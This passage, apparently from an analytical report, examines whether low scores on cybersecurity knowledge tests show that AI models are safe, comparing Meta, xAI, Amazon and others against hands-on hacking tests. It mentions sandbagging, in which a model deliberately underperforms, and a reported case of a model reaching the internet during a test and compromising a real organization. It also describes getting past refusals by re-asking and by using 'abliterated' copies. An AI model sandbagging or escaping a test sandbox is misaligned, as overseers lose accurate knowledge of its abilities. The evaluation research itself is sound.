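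The word "assessed" limits this claim, though. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried more advanced ways of prompting the agent. They also acknowledged that a skilled attacker might do better by retraining the model or giving it better software, and anyone who downloads Llama can do both.

Meta's researchers also reran the exploitation exercises, in which Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by about 22%. They called this incremental progress. But they used the old method, which gave the models no tools and no chance to revise an answer. They cited Google's Naptime, including its improvement of up to 20 times, and left such methods to future work. After Google's results, a modest score in the old format offered little reassurance, because GPT-4 Turbo had gone from almost nothing to a perfect score on one set of these exercises with Naptime, and Llama had outperformed GPT-4 Turbo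 under the original conditions.

The paper's most defensible conclusion is that Llama's risks were similar to those of other leading models. Even that assumes better tools would improve Llama and the other models about equally, but the gains can differ greatly between models, as they did for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

### Code World Model: tools, tuned prompts and repeated attempts

The models in these 2024 results are now far behind the best, and Meta has since changed how it tests. For its May 2026 report on Code World Model, the open-weight coding model that it compared with three rivals, Meta gave the models tools and repeated attempts, two of the changes Google had made.

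Meta also tried different system prompts and reported the best result in each area. It used the settings each model's developer recommended, allowed very long answers, and checked that the rival models performed normally on standard benchmarks, which guards against a set-up fault making a rival look weak. Each attempt lasted up to 15 minutes, and Meta found that successful ones usually finished well before then.

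In the tests on practice machines from Hack The Box, Meta told the models what kinds of flaw were present and which steps to take. When a model failed a step, it received the correct result and went on to the next one. Code World Model still completed only 41% of the steps on average. Failing to take over any machine with this much help is stronger evidence of inability than failing without it.

Meta also described the two dangers it was testing for: a model could automatically take over a well-protected corporate network, or it could automatically find and exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them. A model that can't take over a practice machine even with hints is far from doing either, so Meta's rating of "moderate" risk doesn't depend entirely on the comparison with other models.

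The models' willingness to do the tasks still affected their scores. Meta noticed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a puzzle without solving it, and suggested that safety training might be the cause. Meta saw several of these "soft refusals" from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which solved none of the hard Cybench puzzles. If Code World Model did the same, its score understates what a retrained copy could do. Amazon faced this problem with Nova Premier, but Amazon controlled every copy of that model.

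Retraining the model to stop refusing would have helped settle the question. Meta did not do this because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for a downloadable model, because one expert can retrain it and share the result with others. Meta said it intended to explore this kind of test in future.

The comparison is also out of date. The three other models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, came out in 2025, so readers can't tell from the results how Code World Model compares with the best open models of 2026.

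### Muse Spark and the move to safeguards

Meta's reassurance about its more recent family of models, Muse Spark, relies more on safeguards. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists cybersecurity among three areas of catastrophic risk. If tests indicate that a model would contribute substantially to one of the company's threat scenarios, its release depends on safeguards. Meta says it tested the first Muse Spark model before and after adding safeguards. Publishing both results would let readers distinguish the model's ability from its tendency to refuse, which they could not do from the Llama 3 card.

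Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that using the model in the company's assistant, Meta AI, leaves an acceptable level of risk. In outside testing by Irregular, reported in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved four of six hard or expert-level puzzles at least once but could not complete a full attack scenario. It often handled the individual steps well but failed to combine them, a pattern that neither short puzzles alone nor a count of completed attacks would have shown.

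Meta has also tested willingness separately from ability, using PropensityBench, which gives a model simulated access to dangerous tools and records whether it chooses to use them. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark chose such tools less than other leading models did. It also reports that models under pressure often chose them even when they lacked the ability to carry out the act. Llama 3 had shown the opposite combination, frequent refusals with relatively strong exploitation skills, so neither kind of score can substitute for the other.

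Meta reran part of its safety testing, including cybersecurity, when it added a mode in which several agents work on a problem together, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers a later version, though Meta's developer site now also lists version 1.2. According to Scality (2026), a data storage company, Meta could not rule out "high" cyber capability for version 1.1 without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with them. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) later wrote to Meta about its disclosure that the model had reached the internet during a cyber test and compromised a real organization.

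If Scality's account is right, Meta had moved from arguing that its model lacked the ability to arguing that safeguards would keep users from getting dangerous help. Refusal rates and filter tests are relevant evidence for that argument, as long as Meta keeps control of the model. The 1.1 report describes how the company protects the weights, because anyone with a stolen copy would control its safeguards, as Meta had chosen to allow with Llama.

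## How other developers report security-knowledge scores

Most leading AI developers judge the risk of cyberattacks without a security-knowledge test. The Future of Life Institute has repeatedly compared the safety tests that companies report for their main models. In July 2025, it listed no knowledge test for cyber risk at any of seven companies. Its *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed such tests at one of eight companies, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) listed them at two of nine, xAI and Meta.

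xAI and Meta entered the count because they began to publish more, so the rise doesn't mean that security-knowledge tests are becoming more popular. In July 2025, the institute had found no model card for xAI's Grok 3, and Meta had given almost no detail about its cyber tests for Llama 4. The comparison did not include Amazon, which also reports knowledge scores.

Of the other seven companies in the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied on hands-on tasks. The institute found no cyber test for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. The Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym but did not connect the score to any risk assessment. These counts are approximate because a summary table can miss a short quiz in a long card.

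The institute looks only at each company's main model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the card for a family of smaller open-weight models, has no cyber test either. The table below follows the institute's summaries for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Developer | Document | Security test | Score | Conclusion about cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 card, August 2025 | WMDP-Cyber | 79% | Below a human professional at complete attacks, according to outside testers |
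| Amazon | Nova 2.0 Lite paper by Krishna and colleagues, January 2026 | CyberMetric, SECURE-CWET | Above 85% on both | Below Amazon's threshold |
| Meta | Code World Model report, May 2026 | WMDP-Cyber | 63.6% | "Moderate" risk, adding little to that from existing open models |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 card, 2026 | Cybench (35 tasks) | 96% | Roughly as capable as Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 card, 2026 | Professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles | Near the maximum | "High" capability, below "Critical" |
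| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro card, 2026 | Hands-on "key skills" challenges | Higher than Gemini 3 Pro | Above the alert level, below the critical one |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 4 card, undated | None | None | None |

The three companies that report knowledge scores also ran hands-on tests, and none based its conclusion on the knowledge score alone. Publishing such a score without comment seems to be rare. xAI is the clearest case of a company doing so: it listed Grok 4.20's knowledge score of 91% but discussed only Cybench.

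Comparing a new model with older ones, as xAI and Meta did, is much more common than giving it a knowledge test. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists such comparisons among the common types of assessment, and Anthropic made one in its conclusion about Opus 4.7. xAI may be unusual partly because it wanted numbers. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and the coding startup Magic heavily emphasize quantitative benchmarks in their safety policies, "unlike most others".

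The leading companies do use written tests for biology. Google DeepMind reported results on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the Future of Life Institute lists only hands-on challenges for that model's hacking ability. Developers probably test the two differently because they can let a model attack a sandboxed computer and check automatically whether the attack worked, whereas an equally realistic biology test needs a laboratory and staff.

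Testers put very different amounts of effort into hands-on tests, so a developer that uses them instead of a knowledge test can still underestimate its model. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic gave its models up to 30 attempts at a hacking puzzle and OpenAI gave its models 12. Both companies also tested versions without safety training. The institute found neither kind of detail in Google DeepMind's and Meta's model cards.

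### Both kinds of test on the same models

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lets readers check how well knowledge scores predict hacking. The lab gave 18 models from seven developers four security-knowledge tests (CyberMetric, SecEval, SecBench and OpsEval) and the 40 Cybench hacking puzzles. It ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which produced 21 sets of results. The table groups them by CyberMetric score.

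| CyberMetric score | Sets of results | Cybench puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 88% | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| 88% to 90% | 10 | 1 to 8 |
| Above 90% | 6 | 7 to 10 |

CyberMetric scores distinguish the models that are worst at hacking from the best, but they are little help in the middle, where nearly half the results fall within two points of each other. Among the four models that scored exactly 88.8%, two Llama 3.1 models solved one Cybench puzzle each, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B without reasoning solved two, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved eight. Across all 21 sets of results, the correlation between CyberMetric and Cybench scores is about 0.64, so CyberMetric accounts for about 40% of the variation in Cybench scores.

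Reasoning explains some of the rest. When the laboratory turned on reasoning for Qwen3-32B, its CyberMetric score fell from 88.8% to 88.4%, but it solved seven puzzles instead of two. A developer that looked only at CyberMetric would have missed the improvement.

The results also show how much a "low" score depends on the test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got 83% on CyberMetric, which is higher than the average score of people with security experience on the test's shortest version. The same model got 40.5% on SecEval, a set of more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and solved none of the Cybench puzzles. A company could use the CyberMetric score to advertise the model to security teams and the SecEval score to argue that it knows too little to be dangerous.

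Shanghai AI Lab counted knowledge as part of a model's capability rather than making that second argument. It calculated the safety score for this experiment from Cybench alone, as one minus the share of puzzles solved. From Cybench and a further set of simulated attacks, it concluded that no model had crossed its "yellow line", an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Its Cybench test allowed only one run per puzzle, at most 30 messages and three chances to submit a flag, so more persistent testers might have got the models to solve more puzzles.

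When the laboratory updated its work seven months later, it left knowledge scores out of the cyber section. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead used 32 simulated targets, some with harmless machines among the vulnerable ones and some behind firewalls. They argued that as attacks become more realistic, the bottleneck "shifts from raw knowledge to applied, instrumental reasoning". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335 out of 1.

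Grok 4 had the lowest score in Liu and colleagues' table, 0.012, and succeeded at only one of the 17 simplest tasks. This is hard to reconcile with xAI's own results for the model. Refusals or a technical fault could be responsible. Liu and colleagues named a different model, with a score of 0.075, as the worst performer, so the Grok 4 score should be treated with caution. If the score is wrong, this is another example of a test that made a capable model look harmless.

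### Small and open-weight models

Small models are the most likely to score low, and many of them are open-weight. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models or add filters to them after release, so an honest account of what these models can do is especially useful.

Google DeepMind gives no such account for hacking in its Gemma 4 card. The safety section covers content such as hate speech, harassment and sexual material, and Google reports there that the models rarely broke its policies. The card also lists a rating of 2,150 for the largest Gemma 4 model on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, compared with 110 for the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model. Such a large gain in programming skill is a good reason to check whether hacking skill has also risen sharply.

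Google DeepMind also wrote that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". If those evaluations include the hacking challenges it gives Gemini, the company left Gemma 4's results out of the card. The results may well be reassuring, particularly for the smallest models, which can run on a phone.

Two other open-weight developers brought in outside security testers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the Swiss model's team had Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, test the hacking ability of versions being considered for release. For its own tests of malicious use, the team also ran "abliterated" copies, which are altered so that they no longer refuse, to confirm that the model lacked dangerous abilities regardless of its willingness to help. Meta put off a similar check for Code World Model. The Apertus team's list of malicious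 uses includes "dual use" but does not name cyberattacks, so it is unclear whether anyone tested an abliterated copy for hacking.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model, with about 500 billion parameters. It has sections on cyber offense and on an independent evaluation by Irregular, the lab that tested Meta's Muse Spark. The safety result in the abstract, however, is that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. As with Llama 3, that figure is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who retrained it, so the cyber tests are more informative.

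### What has replaced knowledge tests

Written tests and short puzzles have become too easy for the best models. Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers, and *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that their top WMDP-Cyber score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in the year to autumn 2025. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that by the end of 2025 his company considered public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Testers now ask models to write working exploits for recent flaws in real software, or to attack a whole simulated network. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-5.5 a 32-step network attack. By August 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed it, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

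AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking when AISI tested it in mid-2026, only months after Z.ai had published GLM-5 without a cyber risk assessment.

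DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro did not get as far. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' abilities because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

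Within weeks a stronger open model appeared, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to release the model's weights in late July. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, worked with AISI to examine it. The table gives average progress through the 32-step attack and results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | ExploitBench score | Flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code, of 41 |
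|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% | not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% | 0 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | not stated | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models. It could not run its own code using any of the 41 flaws, which is good evidence of a limit, at least in that set-up. But it completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result does not extend to well-protected companies.

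## What a low score must show before it counts as evidence of safety

Kimi K3 failed to use any of 41 browser flaws to run its own code. This result is informative because an attacker would have to do the same thing. A written test is less like a real attack, so a developer needs more steps to get from a low score to a conclusion about safety. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such steps for cyberattacks.

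A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries already use safety cases. Goemans and colleagues based their template on the inability argument because it was the simplest and because developers were mostly relying on it, whether or not they said so. They offered the template as a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims might be false for a real model.

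### From a kind of attack to a test result

The argument begins with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the AI model would not raise this person to the next skill level, "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues advise starting with the least sophisticated attacks that could do unacceptable harm, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

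A developer can't test a model on real infrastructure, so it chooses proxy tasks that are practical to run and should track the dangerous ability. The template by Goemans and colleagues uses two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Each set needs a threshold, ideally based on experiments measuring how well non-experts and apprentices solve the same puzzles with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues want outsiders to check the choice of puzzles, because a company hoping to release a model has an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on.

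The developer then decides whether to test the model working alone, under a person's supervision, or as an assistant to people doing the puzzles. Testing the model alone matters even when the worry is about human attackers, because a skilled attacker could build an agent that achieves more than they would by chatting with the model.

Finally, the developer reports the results and argues that they show the model's best performance. If the risk model involves sophisticated attackers, testers following the template keep improving the prompts, tools and agent software, and keep fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, until they see no more failures with trivial causes and further effort brings little gain. Independent reviewers then read the records of individual runs. The developer also has to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. Goemans and colleagues thought the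 models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of it.

If every step holds, the developer can conclude that the model won't enable the known kinds of attack. For new kinds that nobody can test in advance, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. That plan can't work once people have downloaded the model's weights.

### A low knowledge score in the template

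Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40% on WMDP-Cyber and concludes that the model can't help attackers. The table compares what the template requires with what the score provides.

| Step | What the template requires | What a score of 40% provides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | An attacker, a method and a target | Questions based on the stages of an attack, but no particular attacker or target |
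| Proxy task | A task that the model would pass if it could help the attacker, with a threshold based on people | Multiple-choice questions with no published human baseline |
| Test setting | A setting that matches how the attacker would use the model | The model answering alone, usually without tools |
| Result | A score below the threshold, with evidence of thorough elicitation | A score, with or without details of how the developer obtained it |
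| Conclusion | The model can't lift the attacker to the next tier | The model doesn't know the answers to most of the questions |

The biggest gap is in the proxy task. The template's example proxy tasks are all hands-on, and Goemans and colleagues expect a developer to justify its proxies with experiments or expert judgment. WMDP-Cyber has some expert judgment behind it, but the developer would still have to explain why a model that fails the questions would also fail to help someone carry out an attack.

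### When missing knowledge rules out an ability

When knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for an attack, a model without it can't carry out the attack, and a model with it may still fail for other reasons. Reflection AI used this distinction for the 50 hands-on puzzles in its Beam report, calling strong performance "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of real-world uplift. Taken literally, this means a model with weak results offers attackers no uplift. But Reflection AI also thought better agent software would probably raise Beam's scores, so a weak result could be due to the software.

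For a low score on a written test to rule out an ability, four things have to be true:

1. The attack requires the knowledge.
2. The model can't look the knowledge up or get it from the user.
3. The test covers the knowledge.
4. The score is the best the model can do.

Some attacks clearly require knowledge. A model that doesn't understand how programs use memory won't write a working exploit for a buffer overflow. But attackers often need only one of several possible ways in, and an overall score doesn't show which of them the model knows. In the first release of WMDP-Cyber, 454 of the 2,225 questions were about exploitation frameworks or tools for keeping control of a compromised machine. A model that could answer all 454 and guessed on the rest would score about 40% (0.204 + 0.796/4), the same as the invented model. Separate scores for each stage of an attack would show where the model's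 knowledge is concentrated.

A low score is even weaker evidence of safety when the model can search the web. A model that gets a question about a hacking tool's options wrong can look up the answer in the tool's online manual. This is a particular problem for WMDP-Cyber, which leaves out questions that specialists considered too sensitive to publish. Most of the remaining answers are probably in manuals, textbooks and blog posts. Turning off search doesn't solve the problem, because a user can paste the manual into the prompt.

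Better access to information seems to help models solve puzzles. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 87.8% on the multiple-choice half of the CTFKnow benchmark but solved 19.5% of actual puzzles without retrieval, a technique that finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, by the CTFKnow researchers, reports that an agent with retrieval and better tools solved 73 of 100 puzzles in one collection, up from 39. Because the agent had both improvements, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from retrieval.

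A model also has to know what to look for and what to do with it. In one encryption puzzle the researchers examined, an agent worked out that it had to factor a large number, but it didn't check the online databases of known factors and ran out of time. A written test taken with search available would measure some of this skill, so a low score on it would be better evidence of inability than a low score on a test taken from memory.

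Whether a test covers the necessary knowledge depends on its format as well as its subjects. On CTFKnow, removing the answer options changed which models did best. Llama 3 70B scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo with the options (86.5% to 85.9%) but 15 points lower without them (36.8% to 51.9%). An attacker has no list of options, so the comparison without them is probably more relevant.

### Is the score the model's best?

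A low score can also come from a fault in the test software. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight security benchmarks, including CyberMetric and SECURE, on ten models and found that a single set-up choice could change a model's score by more than 80 points. In one case, the software stopped the model's output at the first line break, so Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which reasons before it answers, never reached an answer. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

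Most of the effects were much smaller. For example, scoring the answer a model writes instead of the one it assigns the highest probability typically changed the score by 2.8 points among the affected models, though the largest change was 40.9. A developer can catch the large errors by reading some of the model's answers, but one hoping for a low score has less reason to look for a fault than one hoping for a high score.

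Elicitation matters more in hands-on tests. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compares published results on three collections of puzzles and finds that running a model in agent software improved its results more than moving to the next generation of models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes unusually thorough elicitation. Before testing the open-weight models' hacking skills, OpenAI fine-tuned them as someone planning to misuse them might. It counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Meta skipped the fine-tuning when it later compared gpt-oss-120b with Code World Model.

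Training can also suppress a model's answers on a test without removing the ability behind them, and the Frontier Model Forum lists this as a limitation of safety training.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue more generally that evaluations can prove that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. A model that fails a test might still succeed with a new prompt, tool or round of training. They cite the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's exploitation scores when Google's researchers gave it better tools.

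Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people. To rule that out, testers only have to get more out of a model than attackers will, not find everything it could ever do. A developer can do this if it tests a version without refusal training and fine-tunes it for the task, and if attackers can do neither. It loses this advantage if it publishes the weights or somebody steals them. This standard is more useful than proof, and a developer has a realistic chance of meeting it against unskilled attackers, the kind in the template's main example. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testing in 2024 was good enough to meet it.

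### How far a low score lowers the probability of danger

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the template as true or false, and suggest that later versions could give each one a probability. Bayes' rule shows how a test result should change that probability. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 20% of models of a certain kind are dangerous. Dangerous models score high on a knowledge test 95% of the time, and the others score high 60% of the time, because plenty of models know about security without being much use to an attacker. Of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

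| | Dangerous (200) | Not dangerous (800) |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 190 | 480 |
| Low score | 10 | 320 |

Of the 330 models with low scores, 10 are dangerous, so a low score reduces the probability of danger from 20% to about 3%:

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.01/0.33 ≈ 3%.

A high score raises the probability only to 28% (190 of 670). A knowledge test can therefore be quite good at identifying safe models even if it is bad at identifying dangerous ones.

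Now suppose that refusals or weak elicitation lower some scores, so that only 70% of dangerous models score high. Sixty dangerous models now get low scores, and the probability that a low-scoring model is dangerous is 60/380, or about 16%. The developer's estimate started at 20%, so the low score has barely changed it.

This calculation assumes that the problem affects only the dangerous models. If it reduced high scores among the other models in the same proportion, from 60% to about 44%, the probability of danger after a low score would be about 12%. That is still four times as high as with a properly run test.

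How strongly a low score indicates safety depends mostly on how often a dangerous model would get one. xAI, Amazon and Meta have not published an estimate of this for any of their knowledge tests. The closest available evidence is how models that are good at hacking score on such tests.

### Do knowledge scores track hacking results?

No study appears to have set out to measure how security-knowledge scores correlate with hands-on hacking results across models. But several groups have published both kinds of score for the same models, so readers can calculate the correlation themselves. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 that they have no linear relationship, and −1 that one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

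*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) reports both kinds of score for four models, two of them from Alias Robotics, the security company where the researchers work. The table also includes Meta's results for Code World Model and its three rivals, and Shanghai AI Lab's much larger set.

| Source | Sets of results | Knowledge test | Hands-on test | Correlation |
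|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | 21 | CyberMetric | Cybench | 0.64 |
| Sanz-Gómez and colleagues | 4 | CyberMetric | Cybench | 0.12 |
| Sanz-Gómez and colleagues | 4 | SecEval | Cybench | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench | −0.79 |
| Meta | 4 | WMDP-Cyber | Steps completed on Hack The Box machines | 0.96 |

In Meta's figures, four models' WMDP-Cyber scores have a strongly negative correlation with performance on one hands-on hacking test and an almost perfect positive correlation with performance on another. One possible explanation is that Meta told the models which steps to take on the Hack The Box machines, and knowledge may count for more when the planning is already done. But with only four models, both correlations could easily be due to chance. *Safety, or Just Capability* (2026) gives an example of the same problem outside cybersecurity, where the correlation between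 two measures of agent safety was −0.64 across seven models and 0.02 across 18.

Shanghai AI Lab's correlation is the most reliable of these, and its data also give the best support for using a low score to clear a model, since models below 88% on CyberMetric solved hardly any Cybench puzzles. But in Sanz-Gómez and colleagues' data, GPT-5 scored 87% on CyberMetric, the lowest of the five models they gave that test, and solved 28% of its Cybench puzzles, nearly three times as many as Qwen3-32B, which scored 88%. A developer using the cutoff from Shanghai AI Lab's data would have wrongly cleared GPT-5, although the two groups used different set-ups, so an 88% cutoff might not mean the same thing in both.

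A larger study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), compared security tests with general ability instead. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one measure of ability, then calculated the rank correlation between this measure and scores on various safety tests. WMDP-Cyber scores followed general ability closely, with a correlation near 0.9 in absolute value. Scores on the exploitation exercises in CyberSecEval 2 followed it much less closely, at 0.5 or below.

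A low WMDP-Cyber score is therefore mostly a sign of a generally weak model. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that does badly at everything is unlikely to be an expert hacker, but a developer could get the same reassurance from an ordinary mathematics or reasoning benchmark. A low security score is more surprising in a model that does well at everything else. Plausible causes then include refusals, deliberate removal of security knowledge and a fault in the test.

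Adding more knowledge tests may not help much either. In Berriche and colleagues' audit, one underlying factor accounted for about 95% of the variation across 23 tasks from the eight benchmarks, so three low scores on such tests are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

### From ability to risk

Developers often publish their results and a verdict without explaining why the results support it, or what result would have changed their minds. In an extreme case, SpaceXAI claimed that Grok 4.6 scored below thresholds the company had not published. Explaining the reasoning would take much less work than improving elicitation, and would let readers dispute a particular step instead of having to accept or reject the whole conclusion.

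A developer might defend a very high threshold by arguing that tests are much easier than real work. Test tasks are usually short and self-contained, while a real project requires keeping track of a lot of information and learning along the way, so a model could do extremely well on the tests and still be of limited use to an attacker. This argument is reasonable, but readers can assess it only if the developer makes it. Test results may also rarely change what companies do, in which case governments and other outsiders would benefit most from better explanations.

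Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a model's ability is only one part of its risk, which also depends on how often attackers would use it and how much harm they would do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt a model that cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little expertise or helps them evade defenses. The harm is greater if the model attracts capable attackers, makes new kinds of attack possible or brings in people who could not attack before.

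Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models write convincing emails cheaply, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's phishing count fell sharply that year, after a provider of free web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that the difficulty of writing emails never limited phishing, though they acknowledge that attackers may be slow to adopt the technology.

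Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three models on 100 small technical requests that an attacker might make during an attack, such as how to search a Linux system for access keys. The models agreed to help with at least 90% of them, and their accuracy ranged from 33% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless judged the risk moderate, because this sort of help speeds up existing attackers without letting complete beginners carry out an attack. They based this judgment on reasoning about attackers rather than data, and noted that a more accurate open-weight model could change it.

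Lukošiūtė and Swanda object mainly to treating a high score as proof of danger, but their objection also applies to low scores. A model that knows little about exploits could still do harm by making a dull but expensive part of an attack much cheaper. Their results also show how easily a test can understate the help attackers would get from a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with only 8% of the openly malicious requests in HarmBench, a public set, but with 93% of their neutrally worded ones.

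### The case for cheap tests as a first filter

Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threatening, it may be wise to test for many of them and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. That is a good reason not to build an elaborate test for every conceivable ability, but it applies less to written tests, which already exist, run automatically and produce a score that others can reproduce.

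The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Meta and several other large developers, sees a use for measurements that take few resources. In its February 2026 report on cyber thresholds, it suggests that a developer could treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a first signal, then run benchmarks to see whether the model is materially more capable than a reference model. It also notes that tests differ greatly in the resources they require and in how much they can prove.

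But the Forum recommends basing decisions about thresholds on several tests and other evidence, since a single result is unlikely to be conclusive. The abilities it considers strong signs of danger are all practical, and include helping to plan an attack, finding unknown vulnerabilities, writing complex malware and attacking a well-defended target without human help. Microsoft's lowest risk level, which the report reproduces, allows a model to answer questions about security threats, as long as it can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack.

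The Forum names two weaknesses of benchmarks, contamination and saturation. Contamination occurs when a model has seen the questions or related material in training. It inflates scores, so it is a reason to distrust a high score but hardly affects a low one. Saturation occurs when models score so high that the test no longer detects improvement. A low score on a saturated test is no less meaningful, but few models get one, so using the test to identify models that need no further testing saves little work.

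The invented example shows the trade-off between testing fewer models and missing dangerous ones. If the developer fully tests only high scorers, it skips 330 of the 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous. With weak elicitation, it skips 380, 60 of them dangerous. If the test is so easy that 99% of dangerous models and 95% of the others score high, it skips only 42, two of them dangerous.

The filter would save the most work on small open-weight models, but a developer can't recall those after a mistake. It may also save little money, since AISI's simulated network attacks with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost little more than a dollar each to run, and a smaller model would probably be cheaper.

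## STREAM, the EU code and California law: what a card should disclose

Readers can't judge a low score without details that only the developer has, such as whether refusals counted as wrong answers. Three documents from 2025 cover what developers should disclose: a checklist called STREAM, a European Union code of practice and a California law. STREAM, which is voluntary, is the most useful to outside readers. The California law is binding but requires little detail about tests.

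### How STREAM works

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons and has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the developer should report |
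|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat, the scores that would count for or against a dangerous ability, an example question |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, how the answers were graded |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards in place, the prompts, tools and other methods |
| Performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, results under other conditions |
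| Baseline | 5 | Human scores, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the results that would have changed it, forecasts, time allowed for review, disagreements |

A reviewer gives 1 point for each criterion the developer satisfies, 0.5 for partial satisfaction and 0 otherwise. For example, on the criterion about what a score means, a developer gets partial credit for stating whether the test can give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. Full credit requires stating the score ranges, the reason for them, and whether the developer chose them before running the test.

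McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented biology test. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a novice with a science degree, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill and would lead to more testing. None of the Grok cards includes a comparable rule for WMDP-Cyber.

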